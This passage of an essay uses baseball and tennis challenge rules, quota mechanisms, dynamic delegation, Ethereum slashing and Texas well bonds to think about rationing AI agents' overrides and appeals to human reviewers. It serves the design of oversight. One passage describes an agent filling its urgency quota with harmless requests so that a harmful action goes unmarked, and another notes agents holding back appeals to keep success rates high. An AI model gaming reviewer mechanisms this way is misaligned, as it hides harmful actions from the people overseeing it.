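The students in the screensaver experiment paid for every risky visit, whether or not it did harm. A Major League Baseball rule penalizes only mistakes. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through a zone above home plate and a ball if it missed. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, catcher or pitcher can contest that call, and a camera-based tracking system makes the final decision. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when it is wrong, so it can make no more after two failed challenges.

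Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) counted 10,557 challenges in the first full season, or 4.35 per game. Of these, 5,686 succeeded. Catchers were right 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers, who seldom challenge, 40%.

### Less choosy in the ninth inning

Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) breaks challenges down by inning and by how many the team had left. It covers 4,452 challenges through mid-June, and 53.3% of them succeeded.

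| Inning | Success with two left | Success with one left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% of 407 | 81.3% of 16 |
| 2 | 60.7% of 361 | 52.2% of 23 |
| 3 | 56.4% of 342 | 55.2% of 67 |
| 4 | 51.9% of 376 | 68.8% of 80 |
| 5 | 59.3% of 354 | 56.1% of 107 |
| 6 | 52.3% of 384 | 52.9% of 140 |
| 7 | 55.6% of 376 | 57.9% of 178 |
| 8 | 43.6% of 312 | 52.4% of 254 |
| 9 | 36.3% of 300 | 45.7% of 291 |

For teams with both challenges left, the success rate of challenges fell from 60.2% in the first inning to 36.3% in the ninth, mostly in the last two innings. This is probably because players were contesting calls they were less sure about.

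Teams also challenged more often in the ninth inning. Based on the total number of failures, about 18% of teams had lost both challenges by then. The rest made 34 challenges per 100 teams, compared with 20 per 100 in the first inning. The true increase is probably larger, because the home team doesn't bat in the ninth if it is already ahead.

Late in the game, success also depended on how many challenges a team had left. In the eighth and ninth innings combined, teams with two left were right 40% of the time, and teams with one left were right 49% of the time. Up to the seventh inning, the two groups did about equally well, at 57% and 58%. Skill is unlikely to explain the late difference, because a team with two left has not yet been wrong that day and so should, if anything, have the better judges.

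### What an unused challenge is worth

A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has one override, which lets it go ahead without waiting for a person, and three decisions to make in turn. The stakes of a decision are what the agent would gain by using the override there. They are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent learns them only when the decision arrives. The best policy comes from working backwards:

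1. At the last decision, there is nothing to save the override for. The agent should use it whatever the stakes, and gains 0.5 on average.
2. With two decisions left, saving the override is worth 0.5, so the agent should use it only if the stakes are at least 0.5. Half the time they are, and they then average 0.75. The other half of the time the agent waits and gets 0.5. The average of the two is 0.625.
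3. With three decisions left, saving the override is worth 0.625, so that is the least the agent should accept.

With ten decisions left, the agent's threshold should be 0.85. The threshold falls slowly at first and sharply at the end, much as it did in baseball.

A second override lowers the threshold for using one. With three decisions left and two overrides, an agent that waits can use both on the last two decisions and expect to gain 1 in total. If it uses one now, it can expect to gain 0.625 from the other. Using one now therefore reduces its expected later gain by 0.375, so it should do so whenever the immediate gain is larger than that.

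In this model every use costs an override, whereas a baseball team gets to keep a successful challenge. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, worked out the policy for tennis, which has the same feature. In the notation of the first section, a player should challenge if

chance of being right > *V* / (*G* + *V*)

where *G* is the gain from reversing the call and *V* is the value of still having the challenge later. If reversing a call would raise the chance of winning the match by five percentage points and a saved challenge is worth one point, the player should challenge whenever the chance of being right is above one in six. The formula is the deterrence condition for a charge that also takes the gain away, with no deposit and with "charged" meaning "wrong."

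Suppose every bad call matters equally and the player's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A player with one challenge left should use it on the third-to-last call only if the chance of being right is at least 45%. The threshold drops to 33% on the next call and to zero on the last. The average success rate of these challenges falls from 73% to 67% to 50%. Sensible players would therefore have a falling success rate, so the fall doesn't mean they got worse at judging pitches.

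### Do higher stakes explain it?

Calls in late innings often matter more. A bad call in a tied ninth inning can decide the game, which raises *G* and makes a challenge worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. That would lower the success rate even if players never thought about saving challenges.

Baseball-Reference also sorts challenges by leverage, a measure of how much a situation can affect the game's outcome, with 1 as the average. Challenges succeeded 51.2% of the time at leverage below 0.5, 56.7% from 0.5 to 1, 51.7% from 1 to 1.5, 56.6% from 1.5 to 2.5, and 46.5% above 2.5. The rate was lowest in the most critical moments, but it did not fall steadily as leverage rose. If leverage alone determined success, the rate in any inning would be some average of those five numbers, so it couldn't be as low as 36.3%. This argument isn't conclusive, because the top group mixes tense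 moments with desperate ones, but it suggests that stakes only partly explain the success rate.

The mix of players doesn't explain it either. Through mid-June batters were right 47.4% of the time, so even if they had made every challenge in the ninth, the expected rate would still have been well above 36.3%. Pitchers did worse, but they made only 92 challenges in all. Late-inning pitches may be more difficult to judge, since teams usually bring in fresh pitchers by then, and that explanation is harder to rule out.

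The playoffs are a weak test of the stakes explanation. Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, reports that teams made 4.8 challenges per game and that 71 of the first 121 succeeded, or 59%. Both rates were higher than in the regular season, whereas higher stakes alone might seem to lower them. But with only 121 challenges, the five-point difference in success rate could easily be luck. The model also doesn't predict a fall, because if every call in the game matters twice as much, *G* and *V* both double and the formula gives the same answer.

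Tennis provides better evidence because Abramitzky and colleagues could separate the two effects. They studied 2,008 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008, when players were usually allowed two failed challenges per set. Overall, 38% succeeded. The rate was 40.5% early in a set and 34.9% late, and it dropped to 26.5% in tiebreaks, the deciding games of close sets.

They then estimated how much each point mattered to the match and how many points remained in the set, and put both into one regression. The estimated success rate was six to eight percentage points lower for the most important tenth of points than for the least important tenth. With importance held fixed, it rose by about one percentage point for every 7 to 12 additional points left to play. It was 5 to 15 percentage points lower with two challenges left than with one. The evidence for the effect of remaining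 points is weaker, because that effect could not be distinguished from chance when they compared challenges only within the same match.

The value of saving a challenge drops quickly towards the end of a set. About 2% of points involve a close call. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that a player who loses their last challenge with 53 points left has a 67% chance of later facing a close call they cannot contest. The chance is 45% with 28 points left and 12% with six.

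Professional players' challenges raised their chance of winning a match by 1.55 percentage points, which was 97% of what a perfect policy would have achieved. They challenged slightly too rarely, possibly out of embarrassment, since commentators and crowds mock players who contest a ball that was obviously in.

### Charging only for mistakes

Taking away a challenge only when it fails requires a way to decide whether the challenge was right, and baseball and tennis have an unusually good one. The tennis system takes 20 to 30 seconds and has an average error of 3.6 millimeters, and everyone accepts its rulings. Under this rule, a player who keeps being right can keep challenging. Through mid-June, there were three occasions when a baseball team made nine challenges in one game.

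A limit on mistakes is safe only if each mistake is small or somebody can catch it before it does damage. In sports, a mistaken challenge does no damage, because the judge rules before anything changes and the original call stands. But an AI agent allowed two mistakes with a company's databases could destroy two databases before the limit stops it.

The rule therefore suits requests better than actions. An operator could let an agent appeal when a safety check blocks it, or ask a person to look at something immediately, and take away one appeal each time the person finds the request unjustified. This would limit repeated requests, which Chen's risk reserve does not do because a refused request carries no penalty. It would also protect the reviewer's attention, which single-use approvals do not.

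An overconfident agent would still make bad appeals, but not many. The Hardball Times' *Should Managers Save Their Challenges?* describes how Kevin Cash, who managed under baseball's older video-replay rule, challenged any call that looked close and lost his first 11 challenges of the 2015 season. The prospect of losing challenges evidently didn't deter him, but the cap still limited his challenges in each game, however confident he was.

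Operators would also have to avoid judging agents by their success rate. As Abramitzky and colleagues point out, a player who is nearly always right may be contesting only the obvious errors. Similarly, an agent whose appeals succeed 95% of the time could be staying silent about many cases that a person would want to see. Rewarding the agent for that high rate would give it even more reason to hold back appeals.

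### A quota on strong claims

Some judgments can't be checked. If an agent marks a request as urgent, the operator may never learn how urgent it was. An agent that wants quick answers therefore has a reason to mark everything as urgent, which makes the label uninformative. A quota on urgent labels can fix this without anyone having to check whether each one is accurate.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version of this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007). In their main example, two people must choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person prefers one option, either strongly (worth 2) or weakly (worth 1), and all four combinations are equally likely. If they disagree, the one who cares more should get their way, and if they care equally, they should toss a coin. Asking them how much they care doesn't work, because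 someone with a weak preference does better by claiming a strong one, so they end up tossing a coin over every disagreement.

If they face two such choices at once, and each person must claim a strong preference on exactly one, then exaggerating about one choice means playing down the other. A person who cares strongly about one and weakly about the other does best by telling the truth, because they gain more from winning the choice that is worth 2 to them.

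The quota doesn't always fit. Somebody who cares strongly about both choices has to understate one of them. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate that the quota nevertheless halves the errors. An error is possible only if the two people disagree and one cares more. With a coin toss, the wrong person then wins half the time. Under the quota, each person's claim on that choice matches their true strength of feeling three times in four:

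- Both claims are accurate with probability 9/16, and the right person wins.
- One claim is accurate with probability 6/16. The claims then tie, and a coin toss picks the wrong person half the time.
- Both claims are inaccurate with probability 1/16, and the wrong person wins.

The chance of an error is 3/16 + 1/16, or one in four.

The quota matches the true number of urgent requests more closely when it covers more decisions. Suppose one request in ten is urgent, and an agent has to mark exactly a tenth of them. Out of 100 requests, the true number of urgent ones typically misses 10 by about three, so the agent has to mislabel about 3% of them. Out of 10,000, it typically misses 1,000 by about 30, or 0.3%. According to the theorem, as the number of decisions grows, the share of forced lies shrinks to zero, being as truthful as the quota permits is an equilibrium (nobody gains by doing otherwise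 if the others do it too), and the results approach those of a group whose members always tell the truth.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original bound on how many lies an approximately truthful person tells, which was too tight. With three or more grades of feeling, someone with one 3 too many and one 1 too few might report a 3 as a 2 and a 2 as a 1, telling two lies when one would be enough. The share of lies still goes to zero under the looser bound, so the main result holds.

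The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The decisions are independent, so one urgent request doesn't make another more likely.
- Whoever sets the quota knows how often each strength of preference occurs.
- Values are private, meaning that what one party knows doesn't affect how much another party cares about the outcome.
- The total value is the sum of the values of the separate decisions.
- Everyone sees all the decisions before making any claims.
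- No alternative to the intended rule would make everybody better off on average.

For AI agents, private values may be the most doubtful of these assumptions. The quota works if the agent and the operator agree about which requests matter most and disagree only about how many deserve attention. But to hide a harmful action from reviewers, an agent could fill its quota by marking ten harmless requests as urgent and leave the harmful one unmarked. It would then use the right number of urgent labels, but they wouldn't direct reviewers to the harmful action.

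### Discretion that shrinks with use

In practice, decisions usually arrive one at a time. Guo and Hörner study this case in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), with nurses and patients as one application. Suppose a nurse's visit costs the hospital 4 and is worth 10 to a patient in an emergency and 1 otherwise. The patient would like a visit every time, but the hospital wants to send a nurse only in emergencies. The hospital can't charge money and never finds out whether a visit was needed, so it can only make each request affect the patient's later care.

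The best system entitles the patient to a certain number of visits with no questions asked. Each request reduces that number by one. When the patient doesn't request a visit, the hospital adjusts the number, not always upwards, to make honesty worthwhile. The starting number depends on how likely the hospital thinks an emergency is, but the later adjustments do not.

At first, the patient gets a visit exactly when there is an emergency. But after some random length of time, the patient permanently ends up with either a visit every time or none at all. The patient then has no reason to be truthful, because the hospital cannot reduce an entitlement that has run out or add to one that already covers every future visit.

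Luck determines which ending occurs. An honest patient with a run of early emergencies can lose all future care, even if every request was justified. Guo and Hörner also find that the system does worse when needs persist, meaning that an emergency today makes one tomorrow more likely. Payments would reverse the long-run result. Guo and Hörner cite earlier work by Marco Battaglini in which, with payments, decisions improve over time and eventually become fully efficient.

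This model assumes that the hospital always keeps its promises. *Repeated Delegation*, by Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos, considers an organization that can't bind itself this way and relies on an agent who always wants projects approved. The organization can't credibly promise to approve every project from now on, because it would rather stop doing so. The relationship therefore can't end in unlimited approval, and the agent starts with wide discretion but gradually comes under tight control.

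These results suggest that an AI agent that can earn or lose authority indefinitely may end up with none, even if the agent is honest and the rules are the best possible. An operator can prevent this by restoring the agent's allowance every month, as tennis does with challenges every set. But any unused allowance then expires at the end of the month, so the agent has less and less reason to save it as that date approaches.

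### When rationing fails

An allowance that expires at a known time stops encouraging restraint near the end. An agent with three overrides that expire on Friday has no reason to save any on Friday afternoon. Rewarding the agent for unused overrides would help if it wanted the reward, as the students with risk points apparently did.

Hiding the end date works better in the model. Suppose the agent has one override, and after each decision there is a 10% chance that no more will come, which gives ten decisions on average. Saving the override is then worth the same at every point, so the agent's threshold for using it should stay at stakes of about 0.63. With a known limit of ten decisions, the threshold would start at 0.85 and fall to zero by the last decision. An operator could get much the same effect from a rolling window, in which each override comes back 30 days after its use, because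 there is no set day when unused overrides expire.

Extra challenges late in the game make the problem worse. In baseball's extra innings, a team with no challenges left gets a new one at the start of each inning, so it has little reason to save its last challenge in the ninth, even in a tied game. The older replay rule had a similar loophole, because from the eighth inning on, a manager who had run out of challenges could still prompt the umpires to review a call. According to The Hardball Times, the last few innings averaged 39% more challenges than the first seven but only marginally more overturned calls.

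Rationing also does little when the events that deserve an override are rare. The Hardball Times' *When Should Managers Challenge?* estimated that fewer than one play per game would be overturnable on replay, and concluded that managers should probably challenge any call they had an even chance of reversing, whatever the inning. A saved challenge would most likely go unused. If one decision in 1,000 is a real emergency, an agent that makes 100 decisions a month will face no emergencies in about nine months out of ten. It will learn that saving its monthly override is pointless and spend it on something trivial. In a month with two emergencies, it will have no override left for the second. A law of large numbers doesn't help with events this rare, which are often the ones an operator worries about most.

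A quota also works badly if the operator misjudges how often urgent requests occur. If the quota assumes that 10% of requests are urgent and the true figure is 20%, half the urgent ones go unmarked. If the true figure is 5%, half the marks are false. Emergencies also tend to come in clusters. During an outage or an attack, an agent may need a month's worth of overrides in an hour, so a quota that is right on average will run out when overrides are most needed. An operator can keep a separate route for emergencies, but somebody then has to check that they are real.

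All of this assumes the agent cares about its later decisions. An agent that doesn't will use its only override on the first decision, for an average gain of 0.5, whereas a patient agent with ten decisions ahead would average 0.86. The limit still holds the impatient agent to one override, but no longer leads it to save that override for where it matters most.

Sharing an allowance can have the same effect even when everyone plans ahead. A batter who challenges a strike may save his own turn at bat, but if he is wrong, the whole team loses a challenge. Batters do succeed less often than catchers, although catchers also have a better view of the pitch. If ten agents share three overrides, each has a reason to use one before the others do.

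## Deposits forfeited by Ethereum validators and oil-well operators

A deposit that an actor forfeits for misconduct depends on a way to establish the misconduct. Ethereum, a blockchain, has a very good one, because it confiscates deposits only when two signatures contradict each other. Texas requires oil companies to post bonds against the cost of sealing their wells, but the state may take years to learn that a company has left without sealing them.

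### What a validator signs

Ethereum keeps a shared record of transactions on thousands of computers, with no company in charge. Validators keep the copies in agreement. Each validator is a signing key backed by a deposit of at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. In each 12-second slot, one randomly chosen validator proposes a block of new transactions. Every validator also votes once per epoch, which is 32 slots. Validators earn rewards for voting on time and lose small amounts when they don't.

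A vote names the block the validator considers the latest. It also links two checkpoints, which are blocks at the boundaries between epochs: a source that the validator treats as settled, and a later target that it wants settled next. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of a technical guide to Ethereum, every slashable offense involves a validator contradicting something it has already signed. There are three main kinds:

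- A validator proposes two different blocks for the same slot.
- It casts two different votes for the same target.
- It casts two votes, one of which surrounds the other. For example, a validator that has voted to go from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4 may not also vote to go from 2 to 5, because that vote skips the step it has already endorsed.

Contradictory votes are dangerous because Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have backed it. If there are 300 validators with equal deposits, two rival blocks can both become final only if each gets at least 200 votes, so at least 100 validators must have voted for both.

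Anyone who has both signed messages can prove the offense. A validator puts the pair into a block, the others check the signatures, and the software slashes the offender. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) uses the formal term "accountable safety" for this property. If the validators finalize conflicting blocks, a cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of violators and, except with negligible probability, implicates no honest validator.

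### The penalties since 2025

Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade in 2025, sets out what a slashed validator loses:

1. The software immediately deducts 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, which is about 0.0078 ETH out of 32, and begins removing the validator from the active set.
2. It holds the rest of the deposit for about 36 days. During that time, the validator pays the same small penalties as one that has stopped voting. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts these at about 0.05 ETH in total.
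3. Halfway through, it deducts a further amount that depends on how much other stake the network has slashed around the same time.

The owner then gets back whatever is left and can return with a new key.

Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows the first deduction rising in stages from 0.25 ETH to 1 ETH before the Electra upgrade cut it by a factor of 128. The same upgrade raised the most that one validator can stake from 32 to 2,048 ETH. According to the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-7251*, the aim was to reduce the number of validators and so the number of messages between them. A validator with 2,048 ETH now loses 0.5 ETH at once for a single mistake. At the old rate it would have lost 64 ETH, which would have given operators a good reason not to merge their validators.

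An isolated offense therefore costs a 32 ETH validator about 0.06 ETH, or less than 0.2% of its deposit, and most of that is for the 36 days of absence. Under the specification, the validator whose block contains the evidence receives 1/4,096 of the offender's balance. An owner with a second validator could use it to report the first and recover the initial deduction in full, though not the other two deductions. Before the upgrade, the reward was only a sixteenth of the initial deduction.

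Ethereum's code includes a separate reward for whoever discovers an offense, but the network doesn't use it because, according to eth2book, a validator proposing a block could copy the discoverer's report and claim the reward. The network therefore relies on volunteers to detect offenses, though a single volunteer is enough.

### Why mass offenses cost more

The third deduction is called the correlation penalty. Let *B* be the validator's balance, *T* the total stake of all active validators, and *S* the stake slashed from 18 days before the offense to 18 days after it. The penalty is

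*B* × 3*S*/*T*

up to a maximum of *B*. The table applies this to a validator with 32 ETH when the total stake is 40 million ETH.

| Stake slashed in the period | Share of total | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32 ETH (this validator alone) | 0.00008% | 0.00008 ETH |
| 400,000 ETH | 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 4 million ETH | 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| 13.3 million ETH or more | 33.3% or more | 32 ETH |

With a multiplier of three, validators lose their entire deposits when those being penalized hold at least a third of the stake, which is also the minimum share that must vote for two rival blocks to finalize both. Validators attempting this would forfeit at least 13.3 million ETH, or about $58 billion at the September 2025 price. A single operator who misconfigures a computer does not threaten the network and pays almost no extra penalty.

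The formula sets the same penalty for a shared accident as for a conspiracy. If a bug in popular software made a tenth of all validators vote twice, each would lose 9.6 ETH. Owners therefore have a reason to choose software and hosting that few others use, which also makes such accidents less likely.

Scaling the penalty also partly answers Stigler's objection to flat penalties, that an offender who has already lost everything has no reason to stop. Each additional validator that joins an attack raises the penalty for all the others, until the attackers' combined stake reaches a third of all staked ETH. Splitting a stake among more validators doesn't reduce the penalty, because 64 slashed validators with 32 ETH each lose the same in total as one with 2,048 ETH.

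Before Electra, the software rounded each correlation penalty down to a whole ETH. With 40 million ETH staked, a slashed 32 ETH validator would have paid no correlation penalty unless the network slashed about 13,000 such validators within the period. Slashings never came close to that number, and according to eth2book, nobody paid a correlation penalty under the old arithmetic. The new calculation works in billionths of an ETH, so even a small group of slashed validators pays something.

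### Fewer than 500 slashings, nearly all mistakes

By May 15, 2023, Ethereum had slashed 248 validators, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory blocks, according to *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023). In 81% of cases, the slashing came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offense. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counted 414 slashed validators by February 2024, all because of operational errors as far as the company knew.

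CryptoNewz (2025) put the total number of slashed validators at fewer than 500 in September 2025, out of more than 1.2 million active ones. The total included 39 slashed in one event, which Unlock Blockchain blamed on routine maintenance at the staking company Ankr and a move away from another company, Allnodes, that accidentally left two copies of the same validators running.

Slashing usually happens because an operator runs the same key on two computers, perhaps so that one can take over if the other fails, and both vote. The small penalties for missed votes make such a backup attractive. eth2book lists one exception, in which a validator attacked a relay, an intermediary that supplies ready-made blocks.

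These numbers are consistent with very effective deterrence, but also with hardly anyone wanting to attack Ethereum. Nobody has run the network without deposits for comparison. Almost everyone who has forfeited money was careless rather than malicious. Deposits help prevent such mistakes only if they lead operators to set up their computers more carefully.

The losses were also small. CryptoNewz reported that one validator with 2,020 ETH lost around 0.3 ETH, or $1,300. The initial deduction in the specification would alone be 0.49 ETH, so the reported loss may be slightly off, but either figure is less than 0.03% of the deposit.

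### The judgment-proof problem

Slashing never takes more than the deposit. A court can order an oil company to pay for all the harm it causes, but can't collect money the company doesn't have. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof."

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how incentives change when a party can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $1 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the firm can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000.

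The firm will therefore take on projects it should avoid. A project that earns $30,000 leaves it $20,000 better off on average, while other people bear $90,000 of expected harm. The firm will also take too little care. An $8,000 safety valve that halves the chance of an accident prevents $50,000 of expected harm but saves the firm only $5,000, so the firm doesn't buy it.

This example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the law treats the valve as proper care, buying it removes the firm's entire expected loss of $10,000, so the valve is worth its $8,000 price. Shavell proves that a negligence rule leads some firms to take care when strict liability would not. Very poor firms would skip the valve under either rule, since a firm worth $500,000, for example, has an expected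 loss of only $5,000. A negligence rule also doesn't discourage the $30,000 project, since a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

A deposit sets money aside before the firm can spend it or other creditors can take it. This matters in bankruptcy because there often isn't much left by the time environmental costs come up, as the lawyer Kelli Norfleet explains in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026). But a firm worth $1 million can't post a $10 million deposit from its own funds, so either it stays out of the business or somebody else puts up the money.

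### How Texas bonds changed the oil industry

When an oil or gas well stops producing, the operator has to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state usually has to plug it. In 2001, Texas passed a law extending its bond requirement to all operators. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes how operators bought the bonds from private insurers, who set premiums according to each operator's finances and safety record.

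Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the timing of the law to measure its effects. Texas operators renew their licenses every year, in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state. From March 2002, each operator needed a bond at its next renewal. A firm that renewed in February could thus continue for almost a year without one, while a firm that renewed in March needed one immediately. Firms couldn't choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix* finds no significant difference in output or number of leases between firms assigned to different months. (A lease is the right to produce oil or gas from a piece of land, and may cover several wells.)

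The chance that a firm left the industry at renewal rose from about 11% to 16%. The table shows the percentage of firms in each size group that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
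| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The rule had almost no effect on exits among the largest firms. Among the smallest, the exit rate had already risen from 10.0% in 2000 to 16.5% in 2001, possibly because owners knew the rule was coming. In 2003 it fell well below its earlier level, so the rule probably brought forward some exits that would have happened anyway.

Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed also produced about 5% less oil and gas when they had to get their bonds. License renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect, so renewal alone doesn't explain the drop. Leases changed hands unusually often in the month of an operator's renewal and the two months before it, as if firms were getting rid of wells they would otherwise have had to cover. According to Boomhower, most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

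After the rule, departing firms abandoned about 0.025 wells for every lease they operated, down from about 0.08. The number of orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3, but that overstates the improvement in firms' behavior because fewer firms were leaving by then. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association, violations of water protection rules declined noticeably among small drillers but barely changed among large ones.

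The evidence on exits and output is strong, because firms on either side of the cutoff were so similar. The environmental results mostly compare Texas before and after the rule, so they could also reflect other changes, such as the rise in oil prices after 2003. Higher prices make an old well easier to sell and less tempting to abandon. Boomhower found a similar drop in orphan wells when comparing only the years immediately before and after, but that estimate is much less precise. Violations among large firms did not change, which also suggests that the rule mattered, since a general improvement would presumably have affected them too.

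The study measures the rule's combined effect, so it can't show that the threat of forfeiture alone made anyone drill more safely. Some firms may have been more careful because they had a bond to lose, but insurers also charged risky firms more, and many of the firms with the worst records left the industry.

### Bonds that cover a fraction of the bill

Texas bonds are small compared with the cost of plugging the wells they cover. Under Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026), an operator with ten or fewer wells can cover them all with a single $25,000 bond. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* gives typical plugging costs of $20,000 to $180,000 per well. The bond might therefore be enough for an operator with one well, but plugging ten wells would cost $200,000 to $1.8 million, and the bond would cover only 1.4% to 12.5% of that.

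An operator that abandons ten of the cheapest wells saves $200,000 and forfeits $25,000. Even if the state always collects, the deterrence condition is met only if the operator has at least another $175,000 to lose, such as the value of its license or assets a court could seize. The forfeiture alone is therefore too small to explain the results in Texas, and the insurers' screening is a more likely explanation.

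The shortfall extends well beyond Texas. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* estimated from the states' own data that cleaning up the wells would cost $151.3 billion if it were left to the government, far more than the bonds would cover. ProPublica expects the actual cost to be higher because some states don't fully count the cost of cleaning up pollution.

In The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025), Railroad Commission chair Christi Craddick acknowledged that new orphan wells were appearing faster than the state could plug them. At least eight had blown out in West Texas since late 2024, spewing brine and toxic gas, and another had opened a sinkhole 200 feet wide. A bond that covered the full cost of plugging a well would still not pay for that kind of damage.

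Operators can also delay paying to plug their wells. According to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), companies often keep a well producing a minimal amount instead of plugging it. Analysts and environmental advocates told the publication they had heard claims that some companies report the bare minimum to avoid plugging. A commission spokesperson responded that all the wells on one disputed lease were producing.

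An operator can also sell the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied sales of wells across the United States and found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be sold and to end up with low-revenue firms. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as comparable wells but are less likely to be plugged. This doesn't prove that sellers are avoiding clean-up costs, because a buyer with lower running costs might have good reason to keep an old well open longer. But it is what the judgment-proof problem predicts, since a well with a large clean-up cost is worth more to a firm that will never have to pay it.

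These sales can be reconciled with the Texas study, in which production moved to larger and cleaner firms. In 2002, a new requirement that small firms found expensive drove wells towards larger owners, but in ordinary years a bond of a few thousand dollars per well does little to stop sales to smaller ones.

### Offenses that prove themselves

Ethereum's deposits work without a judge because the offense consists entirely of signed messages. Two votes for the same target are enough to prove it, and any computer can check them in a moment. Proving environmental harm takes an inspector to find the leak, an expert to trace it to a well and often a court to decide who owes what. The state also has to find the operator before the operator runs out of money. Ethereum holds a slashed deposit for 36 days and detects most offenses within minutes, whereas a well can start leaking decades after the company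 that drilled it sold it.

Part of the difference is that oil operators usually offend by not doing something, and their main offense, failing to plug a well, is the expensive one. A missing vote doesn't prove whether the validator failed to send it or the network lost it, and Ethereum charges only a small amount for missed votes. An inspector can easily see that a well has no plug, but the duty to plug it begins only when the well is no longer in use, which an operator can delay by pumping a few barrels.

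Easily provable offenses are not always the harmful ones. A backup computer that votes twice usually does no harm, yet its owner is slashed. *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) describes how the crypto wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators after their rewards went to an unexpected address. Owners faced losses, although nobody had stolen their deposits. Redirecting rewards isn't a slashable offense because it doesn't require contradictory signatures.

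Slashing is guaranteed to spare honest validators, but "honest" here means following the protocol, so an operator who accidentally runs two copies of a validator counts as a violator. The chance of wrongly charging someone (*q* in the first section's notation) is close to zero only because the rules define this accident as misconduct. A designer who wanted to slash an AI agent's deposit for a wrongful database deletion couldn't use this shortcut, because a signed delete command looks the same whether or not the deletion was justified.

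Ethereum also doesn't have to measure harm. Its correlation penalty is based on the share of stake slashed, which is a workable rough substitute because the danger to the network depends mainly on how many validators contradict themselves. But the penalty is still a charge, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who expected to gain more than $58 billion or wanted to destroy Ethereum at any price.

### Who can afford a deposit?

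The minimum deposit on Ethereum was worth about $140,000 in September 2025, so most people can't run a validator with their own money. In the years before the rule, a fifth of Texas oil producers had annual revenue below about $27,000 (in 2010 dollars). Posting $25,000 in cash would have taken nearly a year's revenue.

Shavell objects that a minimum level of assets excludes firms indiscriminately. In the earlier example, suppose only firms with $10 million may drill. The firm with $1 million could not drill even if its project would earn $300,000 and it was willing to pay the $100,000 of expected harm. In Texas, excluding some firms was probably beneficial, since Boomhower found a decline in high-cost production, and that production may have done more harm than good. But the exit rates don't show how many of the firms that left were small but careful.

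Letting a third party supply the money solves this problem but can create another. If the $1 million firm's 1% risk is annual, full insurance would cost it $100,000 a year, nine-tenths of which would cover harm that its victims would otherwise bear. A firm that cares only about its average profit won't buy such a policy unless the law requires it. If the law does, the firm will rightly give up the project that earns $30,000.

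The insured firm also takes care if the insurer can check its precautions. If the insurer can check for the $8,000 valve, it can cut the premium by $50,000 for firms that install one, and the firm will buy it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same with or without the valve, and an accident no longer costs the firm anything, so it stops taking even cheap precautions. For example, it won't pay $4,000 to halve the risk, which it would have done without insurance because that would have saved it $5,000. As Shavell points out, compulsory insurance can therefore make firms less careful than they would be with only their own assets at stake.

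Texas insurers could at least look up an operator's history of violations. A company that issues a bond can also normally demand repayment from the operator after paying a claim. This preserves some of the operator's incentive to avoid claims, but not once the operator is bankrupt.

People who pay a company to run their Ethereum validators lose their own ETH when the company makes a mistake, much as owners of delegated bitcoin do on Babylon. The company may lose customers, but it bears any of the loss itself only if it has promised to compensate them or has staked its own money too. Owners can insist that the company's ETH cover the first losses, but that again favors companies with plenty of capital.

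## Deposits and insurance for AI agents

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so a deposit behind its actions has to come from someone else. Under some proposals, the company that runs the agent pays the deposit and an insurer covers losses beyond it. Others would give the agent assets of its own. Most of these proposals date from 2026, and the evidence for them comes from theorems and simulations because insurers have no record of settled claims to study.

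### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

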